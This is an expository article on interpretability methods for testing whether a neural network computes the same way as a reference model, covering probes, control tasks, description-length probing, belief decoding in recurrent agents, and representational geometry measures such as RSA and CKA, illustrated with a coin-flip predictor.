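# Testing whether a neural network runs the same computation as a reference model

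## What it means to run the same computation

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, including whether a network that gives the right answers computes them by a particular known method. That method, written out in full, is the reference model. It might be an algorithm for adding numbers or a statistical rule for learning from experience. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how activity passes from one layer of units to the next, until the answers are right. It does not specify how the network must compute them, so a network may match the reference model's answer to every question and still use a different method. To test whether the methods are the same, researchers try to read the reference model's variables from the network's activity, compare the geometry of internal states, check whether each system can stand in for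 the other step by step, or swap pieces of internal state and observe what changes.

Two networks can produce the same outputs with different hidden activity. The simplest example is a network with two linear layers, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. Braun and colleagues use roughly this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while keeping the network's error at its minimum.

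Q is only a change of coordinates, so it arguably doesn't make the computation different, and a sensible test should ignore it. Networks can also differ in more than their coordinates, even when their outputs match. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network of four noisy units, in which the input reaches the output through all the other units, with a chain, in which it travels along a single path. At the delay at which they respond, the two systems produce the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

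### Memory, belief and state machines

The main test cases come from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe such a network by two functions of the current input xₙ and the previous state sₙ₋₁:

```
yₙ = f(xₙ, sₙ₋₁)     output function
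sₙ = g(xₙ, sₙ₋₁)     state-transition function
```

Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, f, g and a starting state make up a state machine, in which the current state and the next input determine the output and the next state. A reference model with memory has its own f and g. The network's state is a long list of activations and the reference model's may be a pair of whole numbers, but a tester can compare the two systems because both are state machines.

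An agent needs memory when it cannot see everything that matters. An environment is partially observable if its true state stays hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. The best action then depends, in general, on the whole history. The standard remedy, which Kuo, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, set out, is to keep a belief state: the probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything observed so far. Let b(z) be the current probability of hidden state z. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

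```
b′(z′) = η · O(o | z′, a) · Σ_z T(z′ | z, a) · b(z)
```

Here T is the probability that the environment moves from z to z′, O is the probability of observing o in z′, and η is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum uses the old belief and the environment's dynamics to predict how likely each z′ is, and multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which o is more likely.

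An agent that holds the belief state can discard the history. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information from the history that optimal prediction or action requires. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps nothing else. The complete history is also trivially sufficient, but it is usually far from minimal.

### A coin and three networks

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and before the first flip every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The task is to state, before each flip, the probability that it lands heads. An episode lasts at most twenty flips, and the next episode uses a new coin.

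The hidden state here is θ, which never changes, and the predictor takes no actions, so the belief update shrinks to a multiplication. Each head multiplies the density over θ by θ, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. After h heads and t tails the density is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, in whatever order the flips came. The average of θ under that density is the best prediction:

```
P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)
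```

The reference model stores the pair (h, t), the number of heads and tails so far. After each flip it adds one to the matching count and outputs (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Before any flip it outputs 1/2. After heads-tails-heads it holds (2, 1) and outputs 3/5.

The pair of head and tail counts is a minimal sufficient statistic, even though different pairs can give the same prediction. The prediction is 1/2 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but after one more head it is 2/3 from the first state and 3/5 from the second. A predictor that merged the two states would therefore get at least one of these later predictions wrong. A state must hold the information needed for future predictions as well as the current one.

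In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a real network with 20 memory cells on this kind of task, using only sequences of ten flips and never giving it the formula. When they plotted its memory along two principal directions, the picture looked strikingly like the grid of counts. This visual likeness is only preliminary evidence that the network runs the same computation. They also warn that training does not force the memory to be minimal, and that runs from different random starting points can end in different state machines.

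Three hypothetical networks will stand for the possibilities.

- Network A stores the counts h and t in its activations, stores nothing else, and computes the fraction from them.
- Network B stores the whole sequence in twenty slots. Its readout, the last stage that turns the state into an output, counts the heads and tails afresh each time.
- Network C is Network B plus a counter unit. This extra component updates the pair (h, t) after every flip, just as the reference model does, but it has no outgoing connection to the rest of the network. The readout goes on counting the stored sequence.

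| | State after heads-tails-heads | State after tails-heads-heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3/5 |
| Network A | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3/5 |
| Network B | heads-tails-heads | tails-heads-heads | 3/5 |
| Network C | heads-tails-heads; counter at (2, 1) | tails-heads-heads; counter at (2, 1) | 3/5 |

All three behave identically, so a tester could run all of the roughly 2.1 million sequences of up to twenty flips without finding a wrong digit. But after twenty flips, Network A is in one of 21 possible states, while Network B is in one of 1,048,576. Network B is less contrived than it looks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that trained networks often keep separate states for sequences like heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which the optimal predictor merges.

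### Four claims

The claim that a network "does the same thing" as a reference model can mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network and the reference model give the same outputs for the same inputs. In tasks where several actions are equally good, two optimal agents may act differently, so Mikulik and colleagues compare the rewards the two agents earn instead. Networks A, B and C satisfy this claim by construction.

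A researcher may add that the reference model's variables, which for the coin are h and t, are decodable. A variable is decodable if a probe, a small model trained to predict it from the network's activations, succeeds on inputs the probe was not trained on. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reports a typical finding of this type. As a recurrent network learns to estimate the value of actions, its hidden states correlate more and more with the beliefs that matter for acting well. Kuo and colleagues object that decoding measures only correlation. A probe takes the activations at one moment, and its score does not depend on how the network's state changes next or what output follows from it.

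Simulation compares internal states as well as outputs. It requires a fixed map from the states of one machine to the states of the other, such that translating each state in any run of the first machine gives a run of the second with the same outputs. Suppose the map translates a network's internal state as (2, 1), for two heads and one tail, and the next flip lands heads. The network's next state must then translate as (3, 1), and its prediction must move from 3/5 to 2/3. One machine may simulate another that cannot simulate it in return. Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent only when each simulates the other.

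The most demanding claim is that the network and the reference model respond in matching ways when their internal values are changed. For example, setting h to 0 in the reference model at (2, 1) lowers its prediction from 3/5 to 1/3. If some part of a network plays the role of h, the matching change to that part should also bring the network's prediction to 1/3. When interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the reference model have matching effects, the reference model is a causal abstraction of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of what it takes to implement a computation on this relation. Perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that the relation holds. A post by the Stanford AI Lab points to networks that have such accuracy but give some wrong answers under these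 interventions.

The order reflects how much a tester has to show, but meeting a later criterion doesn't always mean meeting the earlier ones. A network could hold h and t in perfectly readable form and still predict badly. Simulation and causal abstraction, however, both require the outputs to agree.

### Three choices behind every test

The tester has to pick a reference model, a map and a set of reference inputs before testing any of these claims. The result holds relative to all three.

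The reference model is a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, and there may be several ways to solve it. Storing the sequence and counting at the end also works for the coin task, but a tester who used that algorithm as the reference would be testing a different hypothesis about the same three networks. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, uses a Bayes-optimal agent as the reference because researchers can write out the full optimal procedure for simple tasks.

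The map translates the network's internal states into the reference model's states, or the reverse. A test needs this map because raw activations can differ even when nothing of interest does, as the matrix Q shows. Testers usually learn the map from data and must decide how complicated it can be. It can be a linear function or, as in the work of Mikulik and colleagues, a small neural network. Philosophers found a problem with this freedom decades ago. An early proposal was that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality" arguments then convinced many that this criterion was too easy to satisfy.

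The reference inputs are the input sequences on which the network and the reference model are compared. For the coin, a tester can use every possible input sequence. When observations are continuous, nobody can list them all, so Mikulik and colleagues draw a sample from a chosen distribution. They say the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents is the difficulty of covering a large enough share of possible experience.

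### Why agreement on tested inputs is not enough

The two million matching answers don't show how the coin networks behave past the twentieth flip. Network A keeps adding to its counts, provided its units can hold the larger numbers. Network B has filled its slots. If it drops the oldest flip to make room for the newest, then after twenty heads followed by ten tails it holds ten of each and predicts 1/2, while the reference model predicts 21/32. Network C makes the same mistake, even though its counter unit holds the correct counts.

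Trained networks can also agree on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. A network could check whether a string had as many opening as closing parentheses, or whether they nested properly, which those in ")(" do not. Both rules fitted the training data equally well because every training string satisfied both or neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but did not nest properly. Some networks followed the counting rule and some the nesting rule. A small group classified these strings by the first symbol alone, though they did not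 use that rule on the familiar kind of string, where it would have failed. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule, and the results for deeper networks varied with the training settings and even with the random seed.

Activations on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar ones. Networks usually applied the nesting rule if they had an attention head (a component that weighs the positions in a string) that tracked where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones. This correlation across networks does not show that the heads caused the behavior. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) examines internal features that causally contribute to a language model's answers on five tasks. These features predicted whether the model was correct more reliably than other features did,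 especially when the inputs differed from the familiar ones.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows the output for every input. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one network that draws a skull, and conventional training produced another that draws the same skull. The two networks' hidden units look radically different, and small changes to the weights vary the picture in coherent ways far more often in the evolved network than in the trained one. Further training also changes the weights, so Kumar and colleagues expect the two kinds of network to differ in how well they learn new things. They concede that single images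 are a toy domain, and they hypothesise that their findings extend to large models.

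## Decoding the reference model's variables

Networks can produce identical outputs and still differ internally, so a tester has to examine their activations. Training a probe is the easiest way to do this. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). Researchers in those years tried to recover word classes, the roles of words in a sentence and sentence length from the layers of language networks.

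A probe is small and quick to train, and it needs only a recording of the activations. The tester doesn't have to alter the network or follow what its later stages do with the information. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* that their probing tools would work just as well on recordings of animals' neural activity. If h is easy to decode from one layer and hard to decode from the others, a closer study should probably start with that layer. Barez and colleagues mention work that goes further and uses a probe's weights to single out individual neurons.

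A probe's failure can also be informative. If a network tracks the counts (h, t) as the reference model does, some function must map its state to those counts, and we train a probe to find that function. If a flexible probe trained on plenty of data can't recover h on the reference inputs, that is good evidence against the hypothesis that the network keeps a running count, however accurate its predictions are.

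### Fitting and scoring a probe

The tester runs the network on the reference inputs and records its activations z after every step. Running the reference model on the same inputs gives the matching values of the variable of interest, v. For the coin v is the pair (h, t), and for an agent in a partially observable environment it is usually the belief state. The recorded pairs of z and v are the probe's training data. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, while a nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers in between:

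```
linear:             v̂ = Wz + c
one hidden layer:   v̂ = W₂ g(W₁z)
```

Here v̂ is the probe's prediction and g replaces negative numbers with zero. If v is a category, such as a word class, a final step turns the probe's outputs into probabilities.

The tester then scores the probe on data that played no part in the fitting. For categories the usual score is accuracy. For numbers it is the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains:

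```
R² = 1 − Var(v − v̂) / Var(v)
```

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always predicting the average. Holding out whole sequences is safer than holding out single steps, because neighbouring steps have similar activations, so a probe fitted on one step can score well on its neighbours. Hennig and colleagues fitted their probes on one session of 1,000 trials and scored them on another. They also added a little noise to every unit, because probes overfit more easily when the network is deterministic.

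Researchers disagree about how flexible the probe should be, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) report both sides' arguments in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Some favour simple probes because they want to find information that is easily accessible. Others favour complex probes because a network may encode a useful property nonlinearly, and a linear probe would miss it.

A probe may fail because the network lacks the variable, because the network holds it in a form the probe cannot read, or because there is too little data. Measuring the sensitivity of the analysis makes a null result much more informative. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) does this by planting a signal of known strength in the data to find out how strong it must be before the analysis detects it.

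### The coin networks

Network A holds h and t in its activations. Even if a matrix Q has mixed them, a linear probe can undo the mixing and recover both with an R² of 1.

Network B holds only the sequence of flips. Suppose each of its twenty slots has one unit that is on for a head and another that is on for a tail. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on every head unit and 0 elsewhere gives h exactly, so its R² is 1 as well. But the probe computes this total, which the network hasn't stored in its memory. The result also depends on how the slots encode the flips. If each slot instead holds +1 for a head, −1 for a tail and 0 when empty, a linear probe recovers the difference h − t exactly but can't recover h and t separately across sequences of different lengths. A probe with one hidden layer can recover both, because g separates the positive entries from the negative ones.

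Network C contains Network B's slots, so the same probe succeeds on it. A probe on the counter unit alone also scores 1. A researcher who used probes to decide where to look would focus on the counter, the only component that doesn't affect the predictions.

So the counts are decodable from all three networks. A probe for something the reference model discards distinguishes them better. After three flips, a probe on Network B or C can always identify the first flip. On Network A, the probe can use only the counts, so when θ is uniformly distributed it can be right at most five-sixths of the time. This separates A from B and C, but not B from C.

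### Memorisation and random labels

A flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself. If the activations only identify the input, a large enough probe could memorise the right label for each input, and its high score would be little evidence of how the network organises information.

Hewitt and Liang measured this ability with control tasks. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives every word in a sentence a vector of activations, and trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech. For the control, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of English connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can only learn the pairings one by one. The measure is a difference:

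```
selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels
```

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so its extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about which layer best encodes the information. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. Dropout, the most common way to regularise probes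 at the time, did not reliably make the larger ones more selective.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising labels for individual inputs, but critics object to the control task used to measure it. The control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, and that the task may therefore look nothing like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it appear to be the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not guarantee that the score comes from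 the probe alone, since the representation may itself contain the information the control task needs.

A single run with random labels can also mislead by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs one control with random labels and another with random directions in the activations. The two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages, so the paper compares the real result with the spread of each.

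Selectivity does not distinguish the three coin networks. After twenty flips, there are 21 possible head counts, all equally likely. Suppose we assign each count a random number and fit a linear probe to predict that number from a network's state. With enough data, the best the probe can do on any of the networks is fit a straight line through the 21 random values, which explains a twentieth of their variance on average. The same kind of probe explains all the variance in h, so selectivity, measured in R², is about 0.95 for A, B and C.

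### The effort a probe needs

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that needs no such search because it penalizes the probe's complexity. Suppose Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, sending n of them without any model takes n log₂K bits. With a probe that gives label y the probability p(y | z), sending that label takes −log₂ p(y | z) bits, which is small when the probe is confident and right. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him.

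In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. She sends the first block without a model. Both of them then train the same probe, from the same random start, on everything Bob has received so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block:

```
L_online = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)
```

Here pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ examples. The total is small if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few. The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

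```
L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | zᵢ) ],   with weights θ drawn from β
```

Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Fitting the probe gives a second distribution, β. The KL divergence measures how much β differs from α, and therefore how many bits it takes to describe the probe in the message.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code took 96 and 515. In the layer below, the probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits, 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov also found that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy varied. Probing with description length is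 still used, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

A short description rules out the possibility that a good score came from a very large probe or a large amount of training data. In the coin example, it also distinguishes Network A from Network B. If h sits on a single unit of Network A, a probe for it needs one weight there and twenty on Network B. But Network C gets the same short code as A because it has the counter, although its predictions come from the same slots as B's. Description length measures how easily a tester can extract the variable, and the counter's missing connections don't make h harder to extract.

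### Why the input always holds at least as much

The third criticism concerns the very idea of measuring how much information a network holds. The mutual information I(V; Z) between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A network computes its activations Z from its input X, and processing cannot add information about V that X lacked:

```
I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; X)
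```

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against treating probing as a measure of knowledge, because an ideal probe with unlimited data would do at least as well on the raw input as on any layer of the network. Hewitt and Liang had earlier acknowledged a version of this point, writing that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

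For the coin, the uncertainty about the counts after twenty flips is log₂21, or about 4.39 bits. Each of the three networks holds all 4.39 bits, and so does a written list of the twenty flips.

The objection is less damaging for recurrent networks, because the input is the whole history and the network sees only one item at a time. If a probe recovers something about an early observation from a late state, the network must have remembered it. This shows what the network remembers, but not how it updates that memory. Voita and Titov answer the objection differently. They agree that mutual information only sets a limit on compression, and argue that a good representation is one from which a simple model can predict the labels.

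### Belief decoding in reinforcement learning

The early studies of beliefs in trained agents used both kinds of measure. Lambrechts measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, in environments simple enough to compute the beliefs exactly or approximately. Lambrechts tested five types of recurrent cell, with four training runs for each result.

One environment was a T-shaped maze. The first observation tells the agent whether the treasure lies up or down, and the agent must remember this along a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. In another, the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. To estimate the information, Lambrechts trained a further network T to give high scores to genuine pairs of hidden state s and belief b, and low scores to pairs whose members came from different moments. This gives a lower bound:

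```
I(s; b) ≥ E_genuine[ T(s, b) ] − log E_shuffled[ exp T(s, b) ]
```

In the 50-step maze without randomness, the belief specifies only where the agent is and which version of the maze it is in. That makes 102 possibilities, or 6.67 bits if all are equally likely. The estimated information was about 6.5 bits for the best agents, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across the five environments, the linear correlation between information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

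Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern the agent's position in the corridor and only one concerns which side the treasure is on. An agent that knew its position perfectly but had forgotten the first observation would pass the 5-bit threshold and still turn the wrong way half the time. The correlations also combine different stages of training, during which memory and reward both tend to improve, so they cannot show that better beliefs caused the better rewards.

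Lambrechts added either one or four irrelevant variables, which drifted at random and did not affect the reward, along with noisy observations of them. As training went on, the hidden states generally held more information about the relevant beliefs and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. A network that stored its entire history, like Network B, would have kept the information about both. The filtering was still incomplete. With four irrelevant variables, the estimated information about them remained higher than the information about the relevant ones, because there was much more of it to begin with.

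Information about beliefs also rose during training when the agent's actions were completely random, although it was lower when actions were more random. Lambrechts tested this for only one type of cell. The study concluded that the network "implements a filter that provides a statistic encoding the belief". Any recurrent network updates its state from the previous state and the latest input, so the word "filter" adds little to the finding that the information is present. Lambrechts followed the networks through training but did not separately compare them with untrained ones or test whether the hidden state's updates matched Bayes' rule.

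Hennig and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and examined how the networks' hidden state changes over time. Their tasks came from experiments on mice, in which an odour signals that a reward, a drop of liquid, will follow after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always arrives in Task 1 but is omitted on a tenth of trials in Task 2, so there the animal can't be sure after an odour whether it is waiting for a reward or already waiting for the next odour. The reference model divides time into steps of 200 milliseconds and has 25 hidden states, which combine the type of wait with the time elapsed.

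The networks had 50 units, and their only goal was to estimate value, meaning the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less. In these tasks value is a weighted sum of the belief probabilities:

```
value = Σₖ V(k) · b(k),   for hidden states k = 1, …, 25
```

A network has to output only this one number, so it doesn't have to represent the 25 probabilities separately. Yet a linear probe explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, averaged over twelve networks for each task. Before the same networks were trained, the figures were 38% and 41%. Training therefore made the beliefs easier to decode, but much of their variance could already be decoded from the untrained networks.

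Poor decoding can also be informative, as the smaller networks show. A trained network with just two units could still match the prediction errors of a model that computes value from exact beliefs, but the linear probe decoded those beliefs much less accurately from it than from the larger networks. This is partly because a linear map from two numbers cannot cover the many dimensions in which the beliefs vary, and a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. Even so, Hennig and colleagues could conclude that a network does not need a belief-like representation to estimate value in this task.

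Hennig and colleagues then compared how the networks' activity and the reference model's beliefs change over time. With no odour or reward coming in, a network's activity settles into a resting state, which corresponds to the belief that the next event will be an odour. They delivered an odour or a reward and counted the steps until the activity returned to rest. The model's beliefs take longer to return after an odour, because a reward may come as late as 14 steps afterwards, whereas a new odour may come as early as about ten steps after a reward. Every trained network also took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward. The untrained networks did not show this pattern.

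The difference was clearest in networks with carefully scaled random connections, where training changed only the final value weights. These networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear probe could decode beliefs from them. However, the best of them took about 200 steps to return to rest after an odour, while the beliefs in Task 2 took 15. On average, these networks took as long to return to rest after a reward as after an odour. Hennig and colleagues concluded that dynamics may be a more robust sign of a task-specific representation than decoding. Their test is coarse, because it compares how long the effects of two events last and does not check each update against Bayes' rule.

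In a further task, the size of the reward depended on a hidden block, which changed at random every five trials. An agent with exact beliefs would have two resting states, one for each block. The trained networks also appeared to have two, and kept them distinct during waits of up to 65 steps, the longest in their training data. Over longer waits without an observation, their activity drifted back to a single resting state.

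## Comparing the geometry of representations

A probe for h scores perfectly on Network B because it reads one variable and ignores the rest of the state. Geometric comparison uses the whole state, treating it as a point in space and measuring how far apart the points for different inputs are. These distances matter because no later stage can respond differently to two inputs that share a point, while even a crude readout can separate inputs that are far apart. On this view, two systems compute alike if they place inputs in the same arrangement.

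The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which model unit corresponded to which recorded channel. Comparing the distances between each system's representations of the inputs doesn't require that matching, so it works even if one system has fifty units and the other stores two numbers.

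### Two scores for an arrangement

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by running the same inputs through both systems. For every pair of inputs i and j, the tester measures how far apart the two states are, first in one system and then in the other:

```
d₁(i, j) = ‖x_i − x_j‖        d₂(i, j) = ‖y_i − y_j‖
RSA score = correlation between d₁ and d₂ over all pairs of inputs
```

Here x_i and y_i are the two systems' states on input i. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) write in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the table of distances captures which distinctions a representation emphasises. Testers often compare two such tables with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranking of the distances. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses this correlation to compare brain scans, electrical recordings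 and network layers on 24 kinds of object.

Two coin flips have four possible sequences. Network A represents HH as (2, 0), both HT and TH as (1, 1), and TT as (0, 2). Network B has a head unit and a tail unit in each slot, so each flip on which two sequences differ adds 2 to the squared distance between their representations.

| Pair | Squared distance in Network A | Squared distance in Network B |
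|---|---|---|
| HT and TH | 0 | 4 |
| HH and TT | 8 | 4 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 2 | 2 |

In Network A, HT and TH are the closest pair and HH and TT are the farthest, but in Network B these two pairs tie for farthest. The rank correlation between the two networks' distances is exactly 0. Network A has the same states as the reference model, so the correlation between Network B and the reference model is also 0, even though a linear probe recovers h from Network B's states without error.

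Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares dot products between states instead of distances. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activations, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is:

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

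The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the score runs from 0 to 1. On the same four sequences, Networks A and B score 1/√2, or about 0.71. Network B's states vary equally along two directions, one for the number of heads and one for the order of the flips, while Network A's vary only along the first. Over all sequences of exactly twenty flips, Network B has twenty such directions, and CKA falls to 1/√20, or about 0.22. So how similar these two networks appear depends heavily on the choice of score and reference inputs.

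Network C scores higher than Network B on both RSA and CKA, but only because of its unused counter. If the counter stores h and t on the same scale as Network A does, Network C's RSA score against the reference model on the four short sequences is 0.77 and its CKA score is 0.95.

### Which differences a score ignores

RSA with ordinary distances and linear CKA both stay the same if the tester rotates or reflects the activations, or multiplies them all by one constant. Stretching some directions more than others changes both. For example, multiplying Network A's t unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, because this is one of the coordinate changes Q that left the linear network's outputs unchanged. Before the change, the starting state (0, 0) is closer to the state after one tail (distance 1) than to the state after two heads (distance 2). Afterwards,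 the first distance is 10 and the second is still 2.

Some scores are unaffected by any invertible Q, including those based on canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the best-correlated directions in two sets of activations. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against these scores. First, once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activations are not degenerate, such a score gives every representation the same value. Second, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar large directions of variation. A score that discards scale would give the same value to two networks that share only their largest directions of variation as to two that share only their smallest.

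This argument is reasonable as an account of how networks learn, but less convincing about what a finished network computes, because the network with the rescaled t unit still counts heads and tails in the same way. The choice between CKA and canonical correlation depends on whether unequal stretching should count as a real difference, as it does under CKA, or only as a difference in notation.

The reference model adds another difficulty, because an algorithm has no natural units for measuring the distance between its states. In the coordinates (h, t), the state after one head is closer to the starting state than to the state after one tail. If we instead write the algorithm with the total number of flips and the number of heads, the state after one head is closer to the state after one tail.

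### Predicting a specific shape

When the reference model tracks a belief state, the probabilities in that state are the coordinates, and the theory predicts an exact shape. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested such a prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move.

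Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. With their settings, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who knows these probabilities starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each state. After the letter A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After A then B it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and after B then A it is about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so order matters, unlike with the coin. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal.

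Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the vector of 64 activations at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear probe by regression to predict the correct beliefs from these activations, and found a plane within the 64 dimensions where the activations closely reproduced the fractal. Because regression might be able to produce any shape from so many dimensions, they ran three controls. The fractal emerged only gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they kept the fractal as the target but shuffled which input went with which belief, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

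On Mess3, however, a probe cannot distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction, because the next-letter probabilities determine the belief through a linear map. A second process avoids this problem by emitting two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. Distances between the transformer's recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. However, the geometry appeared only in the activations of all layers joined together, not in the final layer or any other single layer.

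Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Correct prediction therefore doesn't require the linear geometry, so finding it in a trained network tells us more than the network's accuracy does. They say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked at that process in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule works recursively, with each belief built from the last, but a layer of attention combines all the earlier positions at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they found two fractals. The one at the end of the network matched the beliefs. The one just after attention did not, and a simpler formula accounted for much of its structure:

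```
r = π + Σₛ [ Pr(current state | letter at position s) − π ]
```

Here π is the starting belief. Each earlier letter adds its own correction, calculated as if the other letters hadn't appeared. For A then B, with Shai and colleagues' settings, the sum is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which isn't a probability distribution. The network's next component then has to transform these values so that they form the right shape. The final states therefore match the reference model's, but the network computes them differently. Piotrowski and colleagues also found both fractals with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without being given the beliefs. This addresses the worry about regression better than any shuffled control does.

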